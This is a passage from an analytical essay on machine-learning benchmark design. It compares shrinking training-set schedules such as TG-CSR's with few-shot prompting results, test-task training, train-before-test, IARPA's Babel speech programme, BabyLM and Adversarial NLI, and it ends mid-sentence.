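Another defence of small training sets is that a benchmark ought to measure learning from few examples. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can reach a high score on almost any task with enough training data. Chollet's example is a program that stores past situations with the right action for each and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game without getting any better at generalising.

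Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the information it gets from practising the task. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations go well beyond those in training. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

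Chollet designed the ARC benchmark to fit this definition. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids (3.3 on average), each paired with a transformed version. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and other acquired knowledge, and Chollet lists the basic concepts they assume.

A shrinking schedule limits how many of the benchmark's own examples a system can train on, but it doesn't limit anything else the system brings to the task, including its pretraining. By Linzen's figures, T5, the leading model in early 2020 on the SuperGLUE suite of language tests, had pretrained on roughly 130 billion words, while a person can expect to encounter fewer than 100 million before adulthood. If two systems get the same score from 20 labelled examples but one has read 1,300 times as much as the other, they are not equally efficient learners, though a leaderboard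 would give them the same rank.

Linzen called for test-only benchmarks and credit for few-shot learning, much as the TG-CSR team later planned. Linzen also wanted leaderboards on which every model is pretrained on the same text, which TG-CSR did not require.

Common sense is also an odd subject for a test of learning efficiency, because it consists largely of prior knowledge, such as how far ahead forecasters issue hurricane warnings. A phase with no labelled examples cannot measure learning, and a phase with a few could do so only if the organisers also measured the same system's zero-shot score on the same questions and calculated the gain.

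*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) proposes a more direct measure of how quickly a system adapts, based on online coding. The system predicts each label before seeing it, then learns from it, and the measure is the accumulated loss. This needs only one dataset and no change of topic.

Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. This objection matters little here, since organisers need only agree that efficient learning is worth measuring. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle. That concern also applies to TG-CSR, which covers only four everyday topics.

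### When the task itself is unclear

Labelled examples also show a system what the organisers want. An entrant could not guess from a question about Chloe's hotel that TG-CSR's organisers had set the cutoff between "good fit" and "not sure".

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, 30 of them correct, and annotators rated half of those 30 "very good" and the other half "good". A system that ranks all 100 pairs perfectly but answers "yes" only for the very good ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. It loses a third of the available score only because its threshold for "correct" is stricter than the annotators'. The T0 models' tendency to answer "no" to most pairs may have been partly a mistake of this kind, and a few labelled examples might have corrected it.

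Small samples also leave more wrong rules consistent with the data. Gardner and colleagues point out that a random sample rarely includes two examples that differ in a single detail, so it often doesn't show which details change the answer. A system biased toward simple rules may then learn one that fits every training example but ignores a detail that matters. Chollet allowed three attempts at each ARC test partly because a puzzle might be slightly ambiguous. Extra attempts wouldn't work on a yes-or-no test, because a second attempt would always be right.

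Linzen accepts that models must learn the task from somewhere and suggests using a separate dataset, but that dataset would bring its own artefacts. A simpler remedy would be for organisers to publish the annotators' guidelines with each phase, including how to decide between "yes" and "no", without revealing any labels.

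## Does removing training examples still make a task hard for pretrained models?

The T0 models never received TG-CSR's 81 training examples, so withholding those examples could not have lowered their scores. But other training data did affect performance. In Santos and colleagues' results, adding SuperGLUE to the fine-tuning data raised the F1 score from 0 for T0+ to 60.3% for T0++, a model of the same size.

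Some SuperGLUE tasks closely resemble TG-CSR. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, COPA tests common sense about causes and effects, and a MultiRC question can have several correct answers, each of which the system judges separately. The extra data could have taught T0++ the format, some relevant common sense, or just to say "yes" more often. The last of these could explain much of the jump, since always answering "yes" would score about 46%.

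Comparing one pair of models is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Training on more datasets does not always help, since T0+ trained on more than T0 and scored 15 points lower. One reviewer of the paper that Santos and colleagues sent to the *Semantic Web* journal asked for the score of a smaller model with the extra data, which would have shown whether the jump also occurs at another size. Still, the result suggests that a pretrained model's score on a small benchmark may depend far more on its earlier training than on the examples the organisers supply.

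### A flatter learning curve

The learning curve in the previous section had a removable error of 1.2·n^(−0.4) and a permanent error of 10%. Suppose a model has already learned from pretraining most of what the examples could teach it, so the constant falls from 1.2 to 0.2 and nothing else changes.

| Training examples | Error with a = 1.2 | Error with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13% | 10.5% |
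| 81 | 31% | 13.4% |
| 20 | 46% | 16% |

Cutting the training set from 10,000 examples to 20 adds 33 percentage points of error for the first system and 5.5 for the second, which is pretrained. The cut from 81 to 20 adds only 2.6 points for the pretrained system. Chance typically produces a difference of about 3.5 points between two separate 200-question tests, so the organisers could easily miss the effect of their schedule.

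With these values, dividing a by six has the same effect as multiplying the training set by 6^(1/0.4), or about 88. The pretrained system does as well with 20 examples as the other does with about 1,760.

### What a prompt was worth in 2021

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured something similar on a real model, RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters). They fine-tuned it in two ways. The first added a new output layer that had to learn from the examples what each label meant. The second rewrote each question as a prompt with a blank, which the model filled with an ordinary word such as "yes" or "no".

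They trained both versions on sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size. For each accuracy that both versions reached, they compared how many examples each had needed, then averaged the differences. On average, the version with the prompt needed about 3,500 fewer examples on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, 752 fewer on BoolQ and 282 fewer on RTE. But it needed 424 more on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

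As a control, Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model had to learn, for example, which name meant "yes". On BoolQ, the prompt's advantage fell from 752 examples to about 450. On CB, which has only 250 training examples, it fell from 90 to 12. With so little data, most of the benefit came from the meaning of the answer words, which RoBERTa had already learned in pretraining.

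Of these tasks, BoolQ is the closest to TG-CSR's yes-or-no format. On BoolQ, a well-worded question replaced nine times as many training examples as TG-CSR supplied in phase 1. However, that figure is an average over a range of accuracies, and both versions of the model still needed fine-tuning. The figure does not measure how much a current model gains from examples placed in its prompt.

### Do examples in the prompt still help?

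For GPT-3, examples in the prompt were a substitute for fine-tuning that took little compute. Many newer models are reasoning models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, and in several recent experiments, examples in the prompt made these models perform worse.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For every test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and added them to the prompt with full, high-quality solutions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

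The models often treated the new problem as if it were the old one. In one case, the example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with nearly equal sums, and the model applied the same condition to a question about divisibility by 22, which needed a different one. In other cases, the example contained a useful method that the model failed to apply. When Wang and colleagues had models first extract general lessons from the example and then solve the problem without seeing the example's solution, the models were more accurate than they were without examples. GPT-4.1, for instance, went from 34% to 48% on AIME. So the examples contained useful information that the models failed to use when the examples were presented in the usual way.

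Examples can also do damage through their format. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

| Model | Question alone | Best result with dataset examples | Question plus "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
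| Qwen2.5 | 88.6% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% |

Mathstral and Qwen2.5, which are better at mathematics than Llama, did best without examples. Examples raised Llama's score by 13 points, but a five-word instruction raised it slightly more. The scoring method also affected the results. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked it to restate its final answer. Pushkin and colleagues argue that testing reasoning models with examples now underestimates their ability.

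Several other studies also found that adding or changing examples can fail to help models, or can lower their accuracy. In *Absurd World* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-0528 gets a perfect score on a simple reasoning test without examples, but between 88% and 98% with them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that even improved examples gave strong models little or no gain in mathematics. In one setting of *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples were much longer, and models sometimes answered one of them instead of the actual question.

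The evidence is mixed. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that examples or a "think step by step" instruction helped reasoning models in 72% of their comparisons. With five examples, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 10% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. But the test has only 30 questions, so this is a rise from three correct answers to 13. The starting score also looks wrong, since an 8-billion-parameter version got 36.7% under the same conditions. The larger model's responses averaged 414 instances of second-guessing per question without examples and fewer than three with them. The examples seem to have stopped the model from repeatedly rechecking its work, which is little evidence either way on whether it learned any mathematics from them.

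Results also differ between models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), correct examples raise Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 89.1% to 99.7% but lower Llama 3.1 8B's from 93.6% to 85.6%. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports no consistent trend between zero and five examples on hard problems that combine logic and arithmetic.

Examples most clearly help on tasks whose rules a model cannot know in advance. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed a different fruit on each square of a hidden grid. The model read the list of fruits along a random walk through the grid and had to name the fruit two squares to the right of a given one. Each example used a new arrangement of fruits, so copying an answer did not help. Examples still improved accuracy for all three models in the main experiment, on all five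 grid shapes. They also helped on the ARC puzzles and on tasks in which a model operates a website.

Matsutani and colleagues then found that they could recover the layout of the grid from the models' internal activity about equally well with no examples and with 32. The models represented the layout in both cases, and the examples made them use it in their answers.

TG-CSR resembles both groups of tasks. A current model probably needs no examples to work out that putting up a small tent does not take two days. But the annotators' cutoff for "yes" is a convention, like the arrangement of the fruits, so a few examples might still help. Nobody appears to have tested this on TG-CSR.

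A team can also leave the examples out of its prompt, and a team with enough development questions to notice that they hurt performance will do so. A zero-shot phase removes the option of using examples, which may have helped GPT-3 a lot but may hardly help a reasoning model on a familiar kind of question.

### Test-task training

T0++'s training on SuperGLUE is an example of test-task training, or training on data that resembles a benchmark's task but doesn't contain its test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it badly distorts comparisons between models.

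Developers match pretraining data to tasks in many ways. Qwen's developers included instructions and answers in the pretraining data, and StableLM 2's rewrote some of theirs to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mix of pretraining data partly by checking which mixes did well on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that explicitly selects documents for their similarity to benchmark examples, as scored by a classifier, and by default keeps the top 10% of the text.

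Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models, meaning models without a separate stage of training to follow instructions, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They then compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report practices of this kind. Since newer models often have more computing power behind them, they fitted this equation:

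accuracy = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two other collections. Then they tested all the models again.

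| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models' lead shrank by about 93% on MMLU and about 97% on GSM8K, and none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Older models improved greatly, some from chance level, while newer ones gained little, as expected if they had already been trained on similar examples.

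Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals on the full practice data, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

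In the second, they changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. When they switched MMLU to the cloze format, the newer models' lead on it almost vanished. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily have more knowledge. Memorised test questions would be a poor explanation for a lead that depends on the format.

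The study shows that a model's score without training examples can reflect how much it was trained on similar tasks elsewhere. On TG-CSR, a zero-shot phase would be hard for a model like T0+ and much easier for one like T0++, even if the two had the same common sense. The study covers models up to 2024 and compares them at equal computation, so it does not show that models stopped improving. Larger pretraining runs still produced higher scores after all models received the same fine-tuning.

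### Train-before-test

Fine-tuning every model on the same data can also serve as a standard way to compare models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training data, chose the best version on a validation set, and then ran the test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

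They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning raised the average τ between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% of the time after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

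The gain was smaller among the four commonsense benchmarks, from 0.68 to 0.76, because these already agreed fairly well. Models may have had similar amounts of practice for all four, or the tests may be alike.

Rankings could also agree because fine-tuning rewards a general ability to learn datasets, including their quirks. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by measuring how well each base model predicted new text before any fine-tuning. The ranking on this measure matched the later benchmark rankings well, with an average τ of 0.78. The shared ranking therefore seems to reflect something the models had before fine-tuning. This property is closely related to the amount of pretraining computation, and agreement between rankings alone cannot show that it is common sense.

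The method needs training data, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks provide some. They regret that many no longer do. TG-CSR's plan is the opposite of their recommendation. Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. TG-CSR has 1,192 question-answer pairs in all, so using 1,000 for training would leave 192 for the test.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reduced the requirement to a single labelled example. The model first practises on that example until it learns the format. It then answers the test questions many times without access to the correct answers, and receives a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. On mathematics tests, models fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points before this procedure, and the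 lead almost vanished after it. Versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, a method called distillation, kept a lead, so equal practice does not erase every difference.

The choice of training data matters less with this method. On one mathematics test, the accuracy of a conventionally fine-tuned model varied by over 16% depending on the training dataset. With Wang and Heckel's method, the choice of the single example changed the result by less than 1%. But the method could easily fail on TG-CSR. If a model answers "no" to nearly every pair, its most common answer would usually be "no", and the reward would strengthen that bias.

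### Equal practice or none

The best argument for ending a series with a zero-shot phase is that it tests models as most people use them, without fine-tuning them first. For example, someone might ask a chatbot how long to allow for a dental cleaning without training it on similar questions. For common sense in particular, needing a thousand labelled examples would itself be a failure. A zero-shot test also works on commercial models whose owners do not allow fine-tuning, and it gives entrants no training set that would let their models learn the benchmark's annotation artefacts.

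Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. In July 2025, they recommended making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking. The final version of their paper presents it as a complement to direct testing, which remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to use.

But a direct test does not always predict usefulness well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on commonsense benchmarks with those on practical tasks. A model typically moved by six or seven places, and the top three were rarely the same. Some models were base and others instruction-tuned, so differences in practice may partly explain this.

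Benchmark organisers cannot stop developers from preparing their models for a test, so train-before-test aims to make the comparison fairer by giving every model the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers of later Games did not ban altitude training, and it became common. However, train-before-test also means that every model can learn the benchmark's artefacts, which makes the scores less believable even if the ranking improves.

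Train-before-test is therefore better for deciding which of two models or training methods is stronger, while a zero-shot test is better for estimating what users will get. Neither test rules out fine-tuning as the explanation for a good score, which TG-CSR's organisers had hoped to do, because entrants in a zero-shot phase can still fine-tune on other data, and train-before-test makes fine-tuning part of every score.

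A phased benchmark could combine the two. The practice data need not cover the same subject as the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag using multiple-choice questions they had collected for MMLU. TG-CSR's organisers could have fine-tuned every model on the first three topics, kept all the dental-cleaning labels secret, and published each model's score with and without fine-tuning. A large gain would have suggested that the format had lowered a model's original score.

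The first three topics contain 968 pairs, which may be too few. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 6,400 practice questions cut the pretraining computation older models needed to beat guessing on MMLU by a little more than half, and 64,000 cut it by a factor of about 23.

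## What happened when other evaluation series changed their training data?

TG-CSR's later phases apparently never opened, so it has no scores showing the effect of a shrinking schedule. Babel, a US government speech recognition programme, has such scores. Between 2012 and 2016, its organisers cut the transcribed training speech in their main test from as much as 80 hours to 10 and then to 3, before increasing it for the last round. Other organisers have limited pretraining text or added new training examples in every round.

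### Finding words in telephone calls

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It started Babel because an agency may suddenly need to search thousands of hours of telephone calls in a language that few of its analysts understand and for which no speech technology exists. Building that technology used to take months or years. *Babel* (Harper, 2011) set out a plan to build it in one week with a limited amount of transcribed speech.

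A labelled example in Babel was a stretch of recorded conversation with its transcript. In the test, a system received a written keyword, such as "grasshopper" or "New York", and had to find every place where a speaker said it. Most teams ran speech recognition on the recordings and then searched the output. *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting* (Gales, Knill and Ragni, 2017) reports that recognisers trained on so little data could get 30% to 70% of the words wrong. The teams therefore kept many alternative guesses for each moment of audio, so that a search could find a keyword even when the recogniser's best guess was a different word.

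The score for each keyword combined misses and false alarms:

score = 1 − (P_miss + 999.9·P_FA)

P_miss is the share of the keyword's occurrences that the system missed. P_FA is the number of false alarms divided by the number of chances to raise one, which the scorers estimated at one per second of audio. Suppose speakers say a keyword five times in 10 hours of recordings, and a system finds two of them and raises one false alarm. Its score for that keyword is 1 − 0.6 − 0.03, or 0.37. The final score is the average over all keywords, so a word that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a hundred times. A perfect system scores 1, and a system that reports nothing scores 0.

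Harper set the target at 0.3 and, in a 2013 talk, described it as roughly a threefold improvement on what a search based on speech sounds alone could achieve.

### From 80 hours of transcripts to three

Under Babel's 2011 plan, the organisers would transcribe all the training speech in the first period, at most 75% in the second, and at most 50% in the third and fourth. They would also test each team on a surprise language, and the time to build a system for it would fall from four weeks to one. The target would stay at 0.3. In *Data Resources to Support the Babel Program*, Harper lists less transcribed speech and less development time as deliberate constraints.

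The full training packs shrank much as planned. Fraga-Silva (2016), who worked for one of the participating companies, gives their size as 80, 60 and 40 hours in the first three years. But the organisers also defined much smaller packs, and made these the focus of the second and third periods:

| Period | Surprise language | Transcribed speech in the main test | Planned weeks to build a system | Target score |
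|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (2013) | Vietnamese | 60–80 hours | 4 | 0.3 |
| Option 1 (2014) | Tamil | 10 hours | 3 | 0.3 |
| Option 2 (2015) | Swahili | 3 hours | 2 | 0.3 |
| Option 3 (2016) | Georgian | 40–60 hours | 1 | 0.6, with a word error rate below 50% |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations, and its *Draft KWS16 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2016) describes the three-hour condition. The organisers took short excerpts from the middle of many conversations, so even three hours covered a wide range of speakers. They also cut the tuning data to three hours. The ordinary development set had 10 hours of transcripts, so tuning on it would have undermined the limit on training data. The planners of TG-CSR avoided the same problem by shrinking the development set along with the training set.

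Harper's team also collected seven languages for a period that required only five. Assamese was supposed to be the first surprise language, but the collection went wrong and Vietnamese replaced it. TG-CSR had four topics for four phases, so it had no spare topics.

### How much the cut lowered the scores

According to Harper's talk, all the teams met the target in all five languages with the full pack in the first period. Some also met it with 10 hours of transcripts, usually by combining several systems. So the organisers had evidence that the 10-hour test was feasible before they made it the main one.

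In the second period, teams could build systems with the full pack and with the small pack and test them on the same recordings. *Semi-Supervised Training in Low-Resource ASR and KWS*, by Metze, Gandhe and colleagues, reports one team's results in six languages. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Language | Score with 60 hours | Score with 10 hours | Word errors with 60 hours | Word errors with 10 hours |
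|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 0.50 | 0.35 | 49.7% | 58.0% |
| Bengali | 0.50 | 0.34 | 52.2% | 60.3% |
| Haitian Creole | 0.59 | 0.44 | 45.8% | 55.7% |
| Lao | 0.57 | 0.44 | 43.4% | 54.4% |
| Zulu | 0.53 | 0.37 | 54.8% | 65.1% |
| Tamil | 0.47 | 0.32 | 63.9% | 70.2% |

Removing five-sixths of the transcripts lowered the team's scores by 0.13 to 0.16 in each of the six languages. The test clearly became harder, but every score was still above 0.3.

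The average word error rate rose from about 52% to 61%, a factor of 1.17. If the error follows the learning-curve formula from earlier and enough data could remove all of it, the exponent b is about 0.09. This is near the low end of the range that Hestness and colleagues found for large datasets, and a lower exponent means that cutting data has less effect. The true curve is probably steeper, because the team concentrated on the 10-hour systems and combined more models in them.

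Part of the loss came from missing vocabulary. The 60 hours of Zulu contained 54,000 different words, and the 10 hours only 14,000. As a result, the share of words in new recordings that were missing from the training data rose from 11.9% to 20.2%. But missing vocabulary can't be the main explanation, because in Lao the share rose only from 0.5% to 2.0% and the score still fell by 0.13. With less transcribed speech, the systems also got worse at recognising the words they had been trained on.

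### What the teams used instead of transcripts

Teams made up for much of the missing data in ways that the number of transcribed hours does not show.

One source was untranscribed speech, since teams in the 10-hour condition still had the other 50 hours of audio without its transcripts. Metze and colleagues used their recogniser to transcribe the training audio, kept the half of the segments with the highest confidence scores, and retrained part of the system on them. On a harder set of keywords, this raised the average score from 0.27 to 0.31. For Assamese, Bengali and Tamil, they then did the same with the test recordings, which they had in advance without transcripts, and gained about another 0.02.

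They skipped this last step for Haitian Creole, Lao and Zulu because they could reach the target without it. Teams can stop once they reach a fixed target, so scores somewhat above 0.3 may not be the best possible with 10 hours.

Web text also helped by supplying new words. It raised the Zulu score from 0.31 to 0.36 on the development recordings but did not improve the Assamese score. Metze and colleagues suspected that the Assamese text they had collected was too similar to Bengali.

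Computing power could also substitute for transcribed speech. The systems trained on 10 hours of speech combined 12 acoustic models, the parts of a recogniser that link sounds to speech units, and found keywords about as well as a single model trained on 60 hours. An organisation could therefore either pay people to transcribe another 50 hours or train and run many more models.

By the third period, the main substitute was speech from other languages. In *Multilingual Representations for Low Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword Search* (2015), Cui, Kingsbury and colleagues describe how their team built a Swahili system from three hours of transcribed speech, which contained 28,000 words, compared with 353,000 in the 40-hour pack. The team first trained neural networks on about 1,000 hours of speech in more than ten other languages, which taught the networks to turn sound into features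 useful in many languages. The team then fed these features to a Swahili recogniser, without adjusting the networks to Swahili.

On three hours of Swahili that the team set aside for tuning, systems with features from a single network scored 0.41 and 0.42, and a system that combined two sets of features scored 0.48. These scores are slightly inflated because they assume the best possible cutoff for reporting a match and come from data that the team used to choose settings. The team later won that year's evaluation.

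All ten languages in IBM's network came from Babel's first two periods. The organisers had already given the teams transcripts in those languages, and the teams used them to make up for the lack of transcripts in the third period. Counting only the Swahili, the training data had fallen from 80 hours to 3, but the total IBM's team used had risen to about 1,000 hours.

The shorter deadline did constrain the team. Training the best version of IBM's multilingual network took 21 days, longer than the whole time allowed for Swahili. A version trained on only a sixth of the data in each pass took four days and was slightly less accurate. For the three-hour test, the team had to use faster, weaker versions.

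NIST had teams declare whether a system used only the data supplied for the test language, added data from Babel's other languages, or added anything else, such as web text. In the first period, the teams met the target with only the supplied data. The rules on outside data were loosest in the third period, when the training set was smallest and the organisers allowed both multilingual data and web text in the main test.

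### More data and a higher target

For the last period, the organisers increased the transcribed speech to at least 40 hours, doubled the target to 0.6 and required a word error rate below 50%. Teams had one week to build a system for Georgian, without a pronunciation dictionary.

The systems passed easily. *The Kaldi OpenKWS System* (Trmal, Wiesner and colleagues, 2017) reports a score of 0.70 and a word error rate of 38% for an open-source baseline that did not combine several recognisers. In slides on the programme, Gales and colleagues report about 0.75 for a combination of their best systems.

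Rubino writes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that the teams faced harder goals with less time and less training data as Babel progressed. This is true of the full packs, but the main test in the last period had over ten times as much transcribed speech as the main test in the period before. Rubino does not explain the change. By then, a target of 0.3 was no longer demanding, since teams had reached it with 10 hours and apparently with 3. Raising the target left more room for improvement than another cut in training data would have, and three hours was already very little.

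The higher Georgian scores do not show how much the extra transcripts helped, because scores vary so much between languages. Gales and colleagues built systems of the same design for many Babel languages, training each on the full pack for its language. The systems scored 0.60 in Georgian, 0.41 in Mongolian and 0.29 in Igbo. The gap between Georgian and Igbo is twice the average loss that Metze and colleagues found when they cut the training data from 60 hours to 10.

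Babel shows that organisers can cut labelled data drastically and still have a workable test, and that the cut lowers scores when nothing else changes. It also shows how quickly teams can find substitutes for the missing data. IARPA wanted teams to find them, because a search system for an unfamiliar language is useful however its builders make it work. In TG-CSR, a team that replaced the missing labels with a thousand times as much similar data would have defeated the purpose of removing them.

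### Limiting the pretraining data

BabyLM, an annual challenge that began in 2023, restricts training data, which Babel and TG-CSR left unrestricted. Participants pretrain their own language models on a small amount of text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers chose a word count that is realistic for a developing child. They want to find more efficient training methods and learn which conditions allow people to acquire language from so little.

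The BabyLM challenge has two standard tracks, which limit training data to 100 million and 10 million words. The larger limit is close to Linzen's estimate of how many words a person encounters before adulthood. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both limits for the fourth challenge and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The organisers have kept the word limits fixed instead of lowering them every year. If scores on the same test rise under a fixed limit, better training methods are a likely explanation. Under a falling limit, better methods would raise scores while less text would lower them, so scores could stay flat even if methods had improved a great deal.

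Without a rule about repetition, a team could train on the same 10 million words hundreds of times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the standard tracks currently allow at most 10 passes through the data. A model can therefore process up to a billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, counting repeats. The rules do not limit computation, so a team can still use far more of it on each word.

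*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) allowed teams to train on 102 million Chinese words, with any number of passes over the text. A limit of about 100 million words is therefore less restrictive there than in a challenge that also limits passes, because teams can train for much longer on almost the same amount of text.

BabyLM has also had an extra track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. This may be a sensible way to study how children learn from adults, but the larger model can pass on things it learned from far more text. A word limit means little in such a track unless the organisers limit the larger model or count the words it writes toward the limit.

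In 2025, the organisers ranked models separately on language tasks and on similarity to people. In the 10-million-word track, a model by Edman and Fraser won on language tasks. It learned to fill in hidden words, and its training method changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with ordinary next-word prediction. These entrants tried to get more out of the same text, much as the organisers had hoped.

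A benchmark like TG-CSR could combine such a limit with Linzen's proposal to pretrain every model on the same text. Readers would then know much more about what a "zero-shot" model had seen. But this would have serious drawbacks, because the benchmark would no longer test the models people use, and models trained on so few words might score too low to be informative.

### Adding examples that fool the models

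Adversarial NLI kept its task hard while giving models more training data. In natural language inference (NLI), a system decides whether a passage supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

Data collection took three rounds. Each annotator received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the current model would misclassify. Other people then checked the label. The first round used BERT-Large, a 2018 language model fine-tuned on the SNLI and MNLI collections. The second and third used a group of stronger RoBERTa models fine-tuned on both collections, a third dataset and all the adversarial examples from earlier rounds.

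*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that leading models scored above 90% on SNLI and MNLI but could not exceed 50% on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI. Guessing gives about 33%, and GPT-3 did barely better with a few examples in its prompt. Models have improved a lot since, so these figures show only how the method worked against the models of its time.

The results show that a large training set does not necessarily make a test easy. The annotators searched for whatever the model still got wrong after training. If the model relied on the link between "not" and "contradiction", an annotator could write a sentence with "not" that the passage supported. That example would lower the score of any model that relied on the same link, however the model had learned it. Cutting the training set instead leaves the artefact in the test.

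But low scores on such a test depend partly on how its makers chose the questions. If they keep only the examples that a particular model got wrong, that model starts at zero, even if it would have answered most ordinary questions correctly. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, while a model with a different design may score higher without understanding language any better. Kiela and colleagues recognised this risk, so for a fourth round they used two models with different architectures as targets to make the questions depend less on the weaknesses of one design.

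They also built Dynabench, a web platform that extends the method to other tasks. Annotators see the model's answer immediately and can try again. It began with four tasks: natural language inference, questions about a passage, sentiment and hate speech. For hate speech, researchers started with a model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. They ran four rounds, retraining the model after each one on the original data plus everything the annotators had written so far.

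The share of attempts in which people manage to fool the model gives researchers another measure of progress and indicates how expensive the next round will be. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers got the model to make a confirmed mistake in fewer than one attempt in ten. In a similar project on reading comprehension, annotators needed more time for each valid question when the target model was stronger. People also did worse on the resulting questions, so some of the extra difficulty was not specific to models. Kiela and colleagues expected that trained linguists would have to take over much of the work.

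A shrinking schedule avoids that problem because its organisers can write all the questions before the first phase. But they cannot adapt those questions to weaknesses they discover later.

### Which benchmarks lasted longest?

Each of these series made several changes at once, so none can establish which design choices keep a benchmark useful. Akhtar and colleagues instead looked for patterns across 60 text benchmarks. They found candidates in widely cited papers and in 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, language, answer format and method of construction.

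The researchers calculated a saturation index from the scores of the five best models on each benchmark. In simplified notation, it works as follows:

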